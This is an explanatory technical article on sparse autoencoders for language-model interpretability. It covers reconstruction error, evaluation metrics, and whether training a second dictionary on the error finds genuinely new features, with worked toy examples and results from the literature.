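# Training a second sparse dictionary on the error of a sparse autoencoder

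## Sparse autoencoders and the error they leave

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that represents the internal activity of a larger network, usually a language model, as a sum of a few learned directions. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks compute their outputs, use SAEs because many of the directions match things people can name, such as a landmark or a kind of bug in computer code. In practice the sum does not fully reproduce the original activity, and the difference is the SAE's error. One proposal for dealing with this error is to train a second SAE on it.

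### Activations, features and superposition

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token and each layer, the model computes a vector of numbers called the activation, which has 768 entries in GPT-2 small and a few thousand in mid-sized models. Most current language models are transformers, in which the layers read from and add to a running vector at every token, called the residual stream. Most of the SAEs discussed here take their activations from the residual stream.

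Individual neurons are poor units for explaining a network because many respond to several unrelated things. Under the linear representation hypothesis, a network instead represents a feature, meaning a property of its input, by moving the activation along a direction specific to that feature. Chris Olah, in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), reduced the hypothesis to two conditions, that features combine by addition and that scaling represents a feature's intensity. Both conditions allow a feature to occupy more than one dimension, but an SAE gives each of its units only one direction.

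A space of *n* dimensions has room for at most *n* mutually perpendicular directions, but for far more that are nearly perpendicular. Under the superposition hypothesis, networks use these nearly perpendicular directions to represent more features than they have dimensions. A reading along one direction then also picks up a little of every overlapping feature that is present. This interference is tolerable when only a few features are present at a time.

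In the smallest case, two features share one dimension, so a single number must represent both. Suppose the first feature increases the number, the second decreases it, and the two rarely occur together. A decoder that can ignore negative values then recovers the first feature almost perfectly, and one that can ignore positive values does the same for the second. A purely linear decoder recovers at most half of each feature's variance, however rare the features become, according to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026). This is one reason to put a nonlinear step in the encoder of an SAE. In a real network, Anthropic's *Towards monosemanticity* describes decomposing a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features.

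### How an SAE encodes and decodes

Write $x$ for an activation with $n$ entries. The SAE has $m$ hidden units, its latents, with $m$ usually much larger than $n$. The encoder computes a strength for each latent, and the decoder adds up the latents' directions in proportion to those strengths:

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc})$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{dec}\,f(x) + b_{dec} = b_{dec} + \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i(x)\,d_i$$

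Each row of $W_{enc}$ acts as a detector for one latent. The function $\sigma$ sets most strengths to zero, and the vector $d_i$, a column of $W_{dec}$, is the direction that latent $i$ contributes. The columns together are the dictionary. Some versions subtract $b_{dec}$ from $x$ before encoding, but otherwise the form has held steady, and *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) still uses it. Training adjusts the matrices and biases to minimise, over a large sample of activations,

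$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda\,S(f(x))$$

The first term rewards an accurate reconstruction. The second penalises the use of many latents, and $\lambda$ sets the exchange rate between the two.

The main variants differ in $\sigma$ and $S$. Early SAEs for language models used a ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, and an L1 penalty, the sum of the latents' strengths. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) illustrates a side effect of the L1 penalty with a single latent of strength $f$. If the correct strength is 1 and $\lambda = 1$, the SAE minimises $(1-f)^2 + f$, which is smallest at $f = 1/2$. The latent then has the correct direction but only half the correct strength. Because of this effect, called shrinkage, the error includes parts of features that the dictionary already contains.

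A TopK SAE keeps the $k$ largest strengths and sets the rest to zero, instead of using a penalty term. *k-Sparse Autoencoders* (Makhzani and Frey, 2014) tried this on small images, and *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) applied it to language models. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) introduced the JumpReLU SAE, which gives each latent its own learned threshold. Strengths below the threshold become zero, and strengths above it pass unchanged. The penalty counts active latents, so each one adds the same amount whether it is weakly or strongly active.

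These dictionaries can be very large. Gao and colleagues trained one with 16 million latents on GPT-4. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained dictionaries with up to 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet, although about 65% of the latents in the largest were dead, meaning they never became active on a sample of ten million tokens. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) released JumpReLU SAEs for every layer of the Gemma 3 models, which range from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. The team behind that release has given fundamental SAE research a lower priority, according to Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*.

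### The size of the error

The error is the vector $e(x) = x - \hat{x}$. Two numbers usually accompany a trained SAE. L0 is the average number of latents active on an input. The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) compares the error with the spread of the activations around their mean $\bar{x}$:

$$\mathrm{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \hat{x}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \bar{x}\|^2}$$

Explained variance is one minus this.

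In a toy model with two-dimensional activations, four equally common inputs have activations (3, 1), (3, −1), (−3, 1) and (−3, −1). The mean is (0, 0), and every activation lies at squared distance 9 + 1 = 10 from it. A dictionary of two latents with directions (1, 0) and (−1, 0) reconstructs the first two inputs as (3, 0) and the last two as (−3, 0). One latent is active for each input, so L0 is 1. Every error is (0, 1) or (0, −1), with squared length 1, so the FVU is 1/10 and the explained variance is 90%. The unexplained tenth comes from the second coordinate, whose sign is a binary property of the input that the latents don't encode. The FVU would be the same if the second coordinate were random noise of the same size.

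The three SAEs of Templeton and colleagues averaged fewer than 300 active latents per token and explained at least 65% of the variance, so up to 35% could remain in the error.

A high percentage of explained variance can be misleading, because FVU weights each direction by its variance and a single direction can dominate the result. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that 70% to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of the models they examined lay along one direction, because of a few extremely large values. Their SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance, but when that direction was removed from both the error and the total variance, the same SAEs left 33% of the remaining variance unexplained. If the dominant direction holds a share $w_1$ of the variance and the SAE reconstructs it almost perfectly, the FVU over all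 the other directions is about $1/(1-w_1)$ times the reported figure. An FVU from one model or layer is therefore a poor guide to how much an SAE misses in another.

### Putting the reconstruction back into the model

Variance is also an imperfect guide to what the model uses. Shi and colleagues describe a case from Braun and colleagues in which an ordinary SAE used 593 latents for the highest-variance direction at one site, though changing that direction anywhere after the first token had practically no effect on the model's behaviour.

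Researchers therefore use a second kind of test. They run the model on text up to the SAE's layer, replace the activation there with the SAE's reconstruction, and run the remaining layers. They then measure the cross-entropy loss, which is low when the model gives high probability to the token that comes next. The rise in loss shows how much leaving out the error harms the model's predictions. Adding the whole error back restores the original activation and so the original loss. Researchers can also add an estimate of the error, such as the output of a second dictionary, to the reconstruction and measure how much of the rise in loss it removes.

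Many papers turn the rise into a percentage, the loss recovered:

$$1 - \frac{\mathrm{CE}(\hat{x}) - \mathrm{CE}(x)}{\mathrm{CE}(0) - \mathrm{CE}(x)}$$

Here CE is the loss with the given vector in place, and 0 stands for setting the activation to zero. If the normal loss is 3.0, the loss with the reconstruction 3.2 and the loss with zeros 13.0, the SAE recovers 98%. Even a mediocre reconstruction scores high, because zeroing the residual stream damages the model so badly that the denominator is very large. The 16-million-latent SAE that Gao and colleagues trained scores 98.2% on this measure, yet GPT-4 with the reconstruction inserted predicts text only as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. Other papers use the mean activation in place of zero, and Shi and colleagues caution against comparing percentages across the two conventions.

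### Scoring whether a latent has a meaning

An SAE can reconstruct its input well without having meaningful latents. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide SAE with one active latent per input could reconstruct everything perfectly by placing latents densely throughout the space, but would be of no interest. To learn what a latent responds to, someone has to read the texts on which it is active. For example, the strongest activations of one latent in Claude 3 Sonnet are almost all on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, while weaker ones also occur on mentions of similar bridges and other monuments.

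When a sparse autoencoder (SAE) has millions of latents, there are too many for people to interpret by hand, so a language model has to do it. Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues described an early procedure for this in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023). They recorded a latent's activations on 50,000 fragments of web text, each 64 tokens long, and took the 20 fragments with the highest activations. They gave GPT-4 five of these, with the activation marked at every token, and it wrote an explanation of the latent. GPT-3.5 then used only the explanation to predict the latent's activation at each token in a mixture of high-scoring and random fragments. The explanation's score is the correlation between the predicted and true activations.

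Later versions give the judge a simpler task. In *SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark by Adam Karvonen and colleagues, the judge sees 14 text sequences and predicts which of them activate the latent. Ten are random, two contain the latent's strongest activations, and two come from a sample weighted by activation strength. The score is the judge's accuracy. If the latent is inactive on all ten random sequences, a judge that always answered "no" would score about 71%, so the useful range of scores is narrower than 0 to 100%. This task is close to what Gonçalo Paulo and colleagues call detection in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024). They also use fuzzing, in which the judge checks whether the marked tokens in a text are the ones that activate the latent. An explanation that names the right token but misses the context can do well on fuzzing and worse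 on detection.

Explanations that are too broad can still score well. Gao and colleagues cite a unit that is active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", where an earlier method gave the explanation "stop" a high score. They expect this problem to get worse as dictionaries grow and latents become more specific.

### Why the error matters, and its nickname

An explanation built from latents omits whatever is in the error. Someone checking a model for signs of deception by looking through its active latents would miss any sign the dictionary failed to capture. The same problem arises when researchers trace a circuit, the chain of features through which a model produces an answer. According to Shi and colleagues, Marks and colleagues explained most of a small model's behaviour on subject–verb agreement with about 100 latents, but kept the SAE errors as extra, unexplained nodes. Removing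 the error nodes in the residual stream severely disrupted the model. In another study, which used a relative of the SAE that reconstructs the outputs of several layers' computations, 39% of the weighted influence from input to output passed through error nodes.

What SAEs miss is nicknamed "dark matter", but the term has more than one meaning. Olah used it in 2024 for features too rare to extract. A dictionary with 13 million features included some San Francisco neighbourhoods, but Claude could also answer questions about small coffee shops and street intersections there, so Olah suspected that at least a hundred times as many features remained to be found. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) uses the term for the unexplained variance. The two meanings can refer to different things, because a feature that appears once in a billion tokens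 adds almost nothing to the variance, and a large error need not consist of features at all.

The variance an SAE leaves unexplained could have several sources. Some of it may be features the dictionary has not learned. Some may be dense structure, spread over so many directions that no short sum captures it. Gao and colleagues fitted a scaling law in which the error levels off above zero as dictionaries widen, which is compatible with dense structure. Engels and colleagues also split the error into a part that a linear map of the activation can predict and a part that it cannot. The SAE itself also causes some of the error, for example through shrinkage. A second dictionary trained on shrinkage error could lower the FVU by relearning the first dictionary's directions, without finding any new features.

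So a better fit does not show whether the error contains interpretable features, which is the first question about a second dictionary. In the toy model above, the error does contain them. Two more latents, with directions (0, 1) and (0, −1), rebuild it exactly and recover the missing property. The second question is whether a wider first dictionary would have found the same features. In the toy model, a single dictionary with all four latents would have recovered the missing property too, if two latents were active at a time. With only one active at a time, it could still reach zero error by giving each of the four inputs its own latent, but it would then represent neither property separately.

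## Fitting a second dictionary to the error, with worked examples

Training a dictionary on the error needs no new kind of network. The procedure has five steps:

1. Train a first SAE on a large sample of activations in the ordinary way.
2. Freeze it, so that none of its weights change again.
3. Run it on the sample and subtract each reconstruction from its activation. This gives one error vector per token.
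4. Train a second SAE to reconstruct these error vectors.
5. Add the outputs of the two SAEs to get the stack's reconstruction of the activation.

For a third stage, subtract the second SAE's output from the error as well, and train another SAE on what is left. Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026), in *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders*, call this boosting. If $g_j$ is the $j$-th SAE and $x_1 = x$ is the activation, then

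$$x_{j+1} = x_j - g_j(x_j), \qquad \hat{x} = \sum_j g_j(x_j)$$

Each stage uses the usual SAE loss with $x_j$ in place of $x$, and Gadgil and colleagues use the same penalty coefficient $\lambda$ for every stage. The stages have to run in order, both in training and at inference, because each one takes the previous stage's error as input.

Adding a second SAE should not worsen the fit to the training data, because one that always output zero would leave the error unchanged, and a well-trained one does at least that well. Gadgil and colleagues also prove a bound on the error as the number of stages grows. The proof assumes that the stages together fit the training set almost perfectly, and they call the result unsurprising given its assumptions. The bound concerns only reconstruction, and they suggest that a result about identifying interpretable features would be more useful.

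The name "stacked SAE" can also mean an SAE trained on another SAE's latent strengths, as in *SAE++* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026).

### One decoder, but a different encoder

Adding the outputs of two SAEs is the same as using one decoder that has both sets of directions. With superscripts for the stages,

$$\hat{x} = W^{(1)}_{dec} f^{(1)} + b^{(1)}_{dec} + W^{(2)}_{dec} f^{(2)} + b^{(2)}_{dec} = \begin{bmatrix} W^{(1)}_{dec} & W^{(2)}_{dec} \end{bmatrix} \begin{bmatrix} f^{(1)} \\ f^{(2)} \end{bmatrix} + b^{(1)}_{dec} + b^{(2)}_{dec}$$

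Gadgil and colleagues prove this for any weighted sum of SAEs. In the toy model of the previous section, the joined decoder has columns (1, 0) and (−1, 0) from the first dictionary and (0, 1) and (0, −1) from the second. For the activation (3, −1), the strengths of these four columns are 3, 0, 0 and 1.

Researchers can examine or switch off latents in a stack of SAEs just as they would in a single SAE. The active latents in each stage add up, so two stages with 50 active latents each have a combined L0 of 100. A fair comparison would use a wide dictionary with the same L0.

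The differences from a wide dictionary lie in the encoder and in the order of training. The second encoder in the procedure above takes the error as its input. Substituting $e(x) = x - W^{(1)}_{dec} f^{(1)}(x) - b^{(1)}_{dec}$ gives the quantity that decides whether its latents are active:

$$W^{(2)}_{enc}\, e(x) + b^{(2)}_{enc} = W^{(2)}_{enc}\, x - W^{(2)}_{enc} W^{(1)}_{dec}\, f^{(1)}(x) + \text{constant}$$

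The middle term has no counterpart in an ordinary SAE. It subtracts from each second-stage latent whatever the active first-stage latents already account for.

Suppose one feature has the direction (1, 0) and another has the direction (0.6, 0.8), and the first dictionary contains only (1, 0). When the first feature is present alone with strength 3, the activation is (3, 0). A detector for (0.6, 0.8) gives 1.8 when applied to this activation, although its feature is absent, but gives zero when applied to the error. An encoder applied to the activation could avoid the false reading by using the row (0, 1), which is perpendicular to (1, 0). In a real model with more features than dimensions, there is in general no row perpendicular to all the other features, so thresholds have to suppress the interference.

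Training on the error can also make the second stage learn the wrong direction. When the feature (0.6, 0.8) is present alone with strength 1, the first-stage latent, whose direction is (1, 0), activates at 0.6 because the two directions overlap. This leaves an error of (0, 0.8), so the second stage learns the direction (0, 1). Together the two stages reconstruct every input perfectly, even though neither contains (0.6, 0.8).

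In the alternative design, the second encoder reads the original activation and only its training target is the error. Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, do this to adapt an existing SAE to specialised text. They also leave out the second decoder bias, so that the second SAE contributes nothing when none of its latents are active. In this design the encoders can be concatenated along with the decoders, provided that each latent has its own activation function, as with ReLU or JumpReLU. (With TopK, a stack reserves a fixed number of active latents for each stage, whereas a wide dictionary chooses the strongest from all of them.)

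If every SAE in a stack is a ReLU SAE that reads the original activation, the stack is one possible setting of a wide dictionary's weights. With perfect training on the same data and the same penalty, the wide dictionary could never have a higher loss than the stack, so any advantage of the stack would have to come from imperfect training. A stack whose later SAEs read the error has a more powerful encoder than any single SAE. It could outperform the wide dictionary for that reason alone, without finding any extra features.

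The order of training matters because the first SAE learns its directions without the second dictionary's latents and then keeps them fixed, whereas all the latents in a single wide dictionary adjust to one another. Some wide dictionaries also do a little error-fitting. The TopK recipe of Gao and colleagues uses an additional loss to train dead latents (those that have stopped activating) on the current error, and *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) uses a simplified version of it.

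### Matching pursuit and gradient boosting

Statisticians and engineers were fitting residuals long before SAEs. In 1993 Stéphane Mallat and Zhifeng Zhang published matching pursuit, a method for writing a signal as a sum of a few waveforms from a large fixed dictionary. IEEE's *Matching pursuit algorithms* describes how each step selects the waveform that best matches the current remainder, subtracts its contribution and repeats. The match is an inner product with the remainder, so matching pursuit takes the error as input. It can select any entry at any step, including one it has already used. A stack of dictionaries learns a new one at each stage, whereas matching pursuit SAEs reuse one learned dictionary throughout.

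Friedman (2001), in *Greedy Function Approximation*, developed gradient boosting to predict an output $y$ from an input $x$. Each round adds a simple function, usually a small decision tree, to the sum of the earlier ones. With squared error as the loss, the new function is fitted to the current residuals, the differences between $y$ and the prediction so far. Friedman notes that the method does not readjust earlier functions when it adds new ones, and that the same strategy is called matching pursuit in signal processing.

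In Friedman's gradient boosting, each new function takes the original $x$ as its input, and only the target changes. An autoencoder's input is also its target, so the designer of a second stage has to decide whether to replace both with the first stage's error or only the target. Gadgil et al. and Koriagin et al. both call their methods boosting, but only Koriagin et al. keep the original input. Using the error as both input and target is closer to matching pursuit.

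Krishnaprasad and co-authors proposed a less greedy version, orthogonal matching pursuit. It recomputes the earlier strengths each time a waveform enters the sum, so that the remainder stays perpendicular to every waveform chosen so far. A frozen stack doesn't recompute earlier strengths, and the next example shows one consequence.

### Shrinkage: relearning a known direction

Take a feature with strength $a$ along a direction that the first dictionary already contains. Let $z \ge 0$ be the strength the SAE gives it, and write the loss as

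$$(a - z)^2 + 2\lambda z$$

The factor of 2 only simplifies the arithmetic. Setting the derivative to zero gives a strength of $z = a - \lambda$, or $z = 0$ if $a$ is smaller than $\lambda$. With $a = 5$ and $\lambda = 1$, the strength is 4, which leaves an error of 1 along the same direction.

We now train a second stage on that error. With $\lambda = 1$ again, the best strength is 1 − 1 = 0, so the second stage stays inactive. With $\lambda = 0.25$, the best strength is 0.75, and the squared error falls from 1 to 0.0625, a drop of 94%. But the second dictionary has only learned a copy of a direction in the first. The combined strength is 4.75, the same as a single latent would have had with $\lambda = 0.25$ from the start.

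The same holds in a full dictionary with directions of length 1. If the encoder finds the best strengths, the error has a component of exactly $\lambda$ along the direction of every active latent and at most $\lambda$ along the others. A second stage with the same penalty then cannot lower its loss by copying any of these directions. Real encoders only approximate the best strengths, so some copies may still lower the loss. Rescaling the error before training also changes the result. For example, if someone multiplies the errors by 4 to reach a standard size but keeps $\lambda = 1$, a target of 1 becomes 4 and the best strength becomes 3, which is 0.75 in the original units.

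A second stage with a lower penalty can also find features that the first stage missed. A first stage with $\lambda = 1$ leaves out a feature whose strength is only ever 0.8, because the best strength for it is zero. A second stage with $\lambda = 0.25$ represents it with strength 0.55. Wright and Sharkey (2024), in *Fixing feature suppression in SAEs*, derive the same rule, that an L1 penalty lowers every strength by a constant and removes features weaker than that constant. The second dictionary may therefore contain both copies of strong features and weak features that are new. Comparing directions distinguishes them, because a copy has a cosine similarity close to 1 with some first-stage column.

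Shrinkage looks like a much smaller share of the error in a language model than in a toy network. Bal trained SAEs on a toy network that squeezes 32 features into 8 dimensions, then kept each SAE's choice of active latents and refitted only their strengths. For an SAE with an L1 penalty, this closed 91.2% of the reconstruction gap and raised the strengths by 22.5%. For a TopK SAE, the strengths hardly changed (−0.05%). Wright and Sharkey trained L1 SAEs with 2,048 latents on the residual stream of Pythia-70m, a small language model. In every layer but the last, the reconstructions averaged less than 90% of the activations' length. They then froze the encoder and fitted one multiplier per latent without any penalty. This reduced the squared error by 6% and closed 16% of the gap in perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts text. Letting the decoder directions change too raised these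 figures to 9% and 24%.

The 6% probably understates shrinkage a little, because a multiplier cannot fully undo the subtraction of a constant. If shrinkage subtracts 1 from each activation, a factor of 1.25 turns 4 back into 5 but turns 2 into 2.5 instead of 3. Even so, most of the error in Pythia-70m must have other causes. The refit is still a useful baseline because it improves the fit without adding any directions.

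Shrinkage is also largely avoidable. TopK SAEs don't penalize feature strength, and the Gated SAE of Rajamanoharan and colleagues applies the L1 penalty only to the parameters that detect whether a feature is present. But Wright and Sharkey mention a second cause of low strengths, regression dilution, in which interference from other features acts as noise in the encoder and lowers the strengths it learns. This can happen without a penalty, so a first dictionary trained without one can still leave part of a known feature in the error.

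### A limit on active latents

Removing the penalty does not stop known features from ending up in the error. Take a TopK SAE that allows one active latent per input, and an activation

$$x = 3f_1 + 2f_2$$

where $f_1$ and $f_2$ are perpendicular directions of length 1. Suppose the dictionary contains both. The SAE keeps the larger strength, outputs $3f_1$ and leaves an error of $2f_2$. A second stage trained on such errors learns $f_2$ again and removes the whole error. Allowing the first SAE two active latents would have done the same with no extra dictionary. Matching pursuit would simply have picked $f_2$ from the existing dictionary at its second step.

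The first-stage copy of $f_2$ is active when $f_2$ is the strongest feature present, and the second-stage copy is active when another feature is stronger. Someone reading the texts that activate these two latents could easily form two plausible, slightly different explanations and conclude that they represent two different features.

An encoder that reads the activation would learn a latent that detects when $f_1$ and $f_2$ occur together, although the latent adds only the direction $f_2$ to the reconstruction. The latent has to output 2 for $3f_1 + 2f_2$ and 0 for $3f_1$ or $2f_2$ alone, because the first stage already reconstructs those two. The encoder can do this by adding the two strengths, subtracting 3 and applying a ReLU.

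More active latents nearly always improve the fit, but the improvement may have little to do with finding features. Bal trained TopK SAEs with 128 latents on the toy network, where an average input has only 1.6 active features. Bal counted a feature as recovered if some decoder column had a cosine similarity of at least 0.90 with it. The recovery figures cover only the 22 of 32 features that the network represents well.

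| Active latents allowed | Reconstruction loss | Share of features recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.01064 | 100% |
| 6 | 0.00166 | 53% |
| 9 | 0.00060 | 23% |
| 13 | 0.00031 | 11% |

In Bal's experiment, increasing the number of active latents in a single SAE from 4 to 13 made the reconstruction about 34 times better but the dictionary far worse. Each stage added to a stack of SAEs also increases the total number of active latents.

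Too few active latents can also make the first SAE learn wrong directions. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) shows this in a toy model with five features, two of them active on average, and an SAE with an L0 of 1.8. When one feature is positively correlated with the other four, the latents for those four each contain a positive component of it. With a negative correlation the component is negative, and with no correlation there is no mixing. When features are correlated, then, the first SAE both leaves features out of its reconstruction and gets its own latents' directions wrong, so the second dictionary has to fit an error that depends on those wrong directions.

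### Mixed features: learning a contrast

Suppose a model represents "this text is computer code" along (1, 0) and "the code is in Python" along (0, 1). All the inputs are code and half are Python, so the activations (1, 0) and (1, 1) are equally common. The first stage has one latent and, for the moment, no biases.

The latent's best direction is the one that minimises the average squared error over both points. It is the leading eigenvector of the average of $xx^\top$, here the matrix

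$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

and comes out at about (0.85, 0.53). This mixture leaves an average squared error of 0.19. The direction (1, 0), which would represent the code feature correctly, leaves 0.5.

| Activation | Strength | Reconstruction | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.85 | (0.72, 0.45) | (0.28, −0.45) |
| (1, 1) | 1.38 | (1.17, 0.72) | (−0.17, 0.28) |

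Both errors lie on the line perpendicular to (0.85, 0.53), in opposite directions. A second dictionary can fit them exactly with two latents, one with direction (0.53, −0.85) that is active on code that isn't Python, and one with direction (−0.53, 0.85) that is active on Python. If the dictionary has only one latent, fitting the error on code that isn't Python gives the lower loss, because that error is larger. The second dictionary cannot recover the direction (0, 1), because it is not on the line.

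The latent for Python would do well in an interpretability test because it is active on exactly the right inputs. But adding its direction to an activation strengthens the Python feature and weakens the code feature. The second stage has learned the contrast between two kinds of input that a first-stage latent mixes. Comparing directions between the dictionaries exposes copies, but it would not flag this latent, which is perpendicular to everything in the first dictionary and so looks entirely new.

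A first-stage bias of (1, 0) would fix this example by supplying the code feature on every input, leaving (0, 1) for the latent. But this works only if every input is code. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) tested a 50-dimensional version in which most inputs contained neither feature. The broader feature was present on 25% of inputs, and the narrower one on a fifth of those and no others. They trained an SAE with one latent, and the latent's cosine similarity with the narrower feature was about a quarter of its similarity with the broader one. The eigenvector calculation gives a ratio of 0.24 for these frequencies. A stronger L1 penalty did not help, because the narrower feature never occurs without the broader one and so never makes the latent active on additional inputs.

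Chanin and colleagues call this mixing feature hedging and attribute it to the reconstruction loss in an SAE that is too narrow. To look for it in SAEs trained on the language model Gemma-2-2b, they added 64 latents to each trained SAE, then continued training both the enlarged SAE and an unchanged copy. If the old latents had been hedging, training with the new ones should remove the components of other features from them. The old directions did shift along the new ones by more than chance would explain, at every width from 128 to 65,536 latents and most strongly at 4,096 and below. This correction cannot happen in a stack, because the first-stage directions are frozen and keep any such components however many stages follow.

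Training both latents together does not necessarily produce (0, 1) either. Suppose a dictionary has two latents with directions of length 1, and the L1 penalty is small enough that reconstruction is nearly perfect. If the directions are the true features (1, 0) and (0, 1), reconstructing the activation (1, 0) takes a total strength of 1, and reconstructing (1, 1) takes 2. If the second direction is instead the compound (0.71, 0.71), reconstructing (1, 1) takes only 1.41, so the penalty is lower and the reconstruction is just as good. No dictionary can improve on this, because directions of length 1 cannot add up to a vector longer than their total strength.

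One of the resulting latents responds to code that isn't Python and the other to Python code, and both include the code feature. Chanin and colleagues call this pattern feature absorption, in which the latent for the broader feature switches off whenever the narrower feature is present. The compound direction has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with (0, 1), and the stack's contrast has one of 0.85, so the stack is closer by that measure, although neither direction is correct.

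A wide dictionary has a clearer advantage when the second feature sometimes occurs alone, say in prose about Python. This adds a third activation, (0, 1). Because strengths cannot be negative, two latents that reconstruct all three activations with the smallest total strength must have the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1). Chanin and colleagues found that an SAE with two latents learned the true features, whether the features were positively or negatively correlated. An SAE with one latent mixed them, except when the penalty was strong and the correlation was weak and positive. A stack that begins with the single latent would keep the mixture.

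Adding a third latent brings the compound back. With (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71) all available, the L1 penalty on Python code is lowest when only the compound latent is active. The post *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* set out to test this tendency directly. Its first dataset was a poor test because the features in the data were not the intended ones, as one author conceded in the comments.

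## What a wider dictionary takes up and what it leaves

A single wide dictionary trained from scratch can correct mixtures that a stack with a frozen first stage would keep. But it doesn't reuse the first stage's training, and wider dictionaries need more data. For SAEs on GPT-4, Gao and colleagues found that the number of tokens needed before the loss stops falling grows roughly as the 0.65 power of the number of latents, so doubling the width takes about 57% more tokens.

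### How the error falls with width

Gao and colleagues trained TopK SAEs of many sizes on GPT-4 and fitted one formula to their errors. With $n$ latents, of which $k$ are active on each input, it is

$$L(n,k) = \exp(-0.50 + 0.26 \ln k - 0.017 \ln n - 0.042 \ln k \ln n) + \exp(-1.32 - 0.085 \ln k)$$

Here $L$ is the squared error divided by the error of always predicting the mean, which makes it an FVU. Only the first term contains $n$. For $k = 32$ the formula reduces to about

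$$L \approx 1.49\,n^{-0.16} + 0.20$$

At 131,072 latents, the formula gives an FVU of 0.42, of which 0.22 comes from the first term. With 128 times as many latents, about 16.8 million, the first term falls to 0.10 and the FVU to 0.30. The remaining 0.20 does not depend on the number of latents, $n$. Allowing more active latents, as a stack does, lowers this remainder only slowly, to 0.18 at $k = 128$.

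The constant surprised Gao and colleagues, because a large enough SAE can reproduce any activation. They kept it because the fit was much worse without it. It therefore describes the range of sizes they trained and is not a proven limit. They suspect that activations contain a spectrum of components, some with much less structure than others. To see what the extreme case would look like, they trained SAEs on pure Gaussian noise with 768 dimensions. The error fell with an exponent of −0.04, against about −0.26 for GPT-2 small, whose activations have the same number of dimensions. At −0.04, a thousandfold increase in width removes only a quarter of the error, so over any practical range a noise-like component would look constant. A second sparse dictionary should make equally slow progress on it. (The nonlinear part of the error in Gemma 2, which Engels and colleagues found to be roughly constant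 as dictionaries widen, behaves in a similar way.)

The formula comes from one layer of one model. In *The Geometric Wall*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) fitted scaling curves to 844 public SAEs covering all 68 layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and found that the benefit of extra width varies from layer to layer. Much of this variation follows the geometry of the activations. To separate two geometric causes, they also trained SAEs on 150 synthetic surfaces. The number of dimensions of the surface determined how quickly the error fell with width, and its curvature determined how much error remained at the largest width. Curvature is therefore another possible explanation for the constant, because a sum of a few straight directions can only approximate a curved surface. The evidence from Gemma is more limited, because most layers have only two widths in common, too few to fit a constant.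 At the few layers with enough widths, the fitted constants followed the predicted order.

### New latents and re-expressed ones

The extra latents in a wider dictionary could lower the error by capturing information that the smaller dictionary missed, or by dividing up what it already had. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test, called stitching, to tell these apart. The test adds the output of one latent from a larger SAE to the output of a smaller SAE and measures whether the reconstruction improves. The error should fall if the latent carries new information, and rise if the smaller SAE already represents that information, because the sum then counts it twice.

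Eight SAEs trained on layer 8 of GPT-2 small with the same L1 penalty ranged from 768 latents to 98,304. The mean squared error fell from 2.72 in the smallest to 1.14 in the largest. Part of the early gain came with a higher L0, but the SAEs with 12,288 and 98,304 latents both had an L0 of 43.9, and the wider one's error was 21% lower.

Testing every combination of latents would be impossible, so they first sorted the latents of each larger SAE by direction. A latent counts as "novel" if its cosine similarity with every latent in the smaller SAE is below 0.7, and otherwise as a "reconstruction" latent. Bussmann and Leask, in *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, an earlier account of the work, give the counts for adding each of 1,536 latents to the 768-latent SAE:

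| Group | Latents | Error falls | Error rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novel | 657 | 628 | 29 |
| Reconstruction | 879 | 281 | 598 |

Adding all 657 novel latents to the smaller SAE cut its error by almost 10%. The full 1,536-latent SAE's error is 18% lower than the smaller one's, so new information accounts for roughly half of the gain from doubling the width.

One of the novel latents is active on the phrase "make sure". The closest latent in the smaller SAE, with a cosine similarity of 0.35, is active on words such as "suggest" and "note". The smaller SAE's error averages 3.29 where the "make sure" latent is active and 2.70 elsewhere. In the larger SAE, this difference is half as big. A second dictionary can find the missing feature only if the smaller SAE's error is larger where the feature is active, as it is here.

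Leask and colleagues chose the 0.7 threshold by looking at the same data, and they lowered it to 0.4 for a different model, Gemma 2 2B, where they compared two SAEs with 16,384 and 32,768 latents. As a control, they also compared SAEs of the same size that differed only in their random seed, and 94% of latents had a counterpart above 0.7. Chance differences in training therefore make about 6% of latents look novel, far fewer than the 43% in the comparison above.

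The test would be less reliable for a stack. In the previous section's example of code and Python, the contrast latent is perpendicular to the first-stage latent and lowers the error when added, so it would pass both parts of the test without matching either feature.

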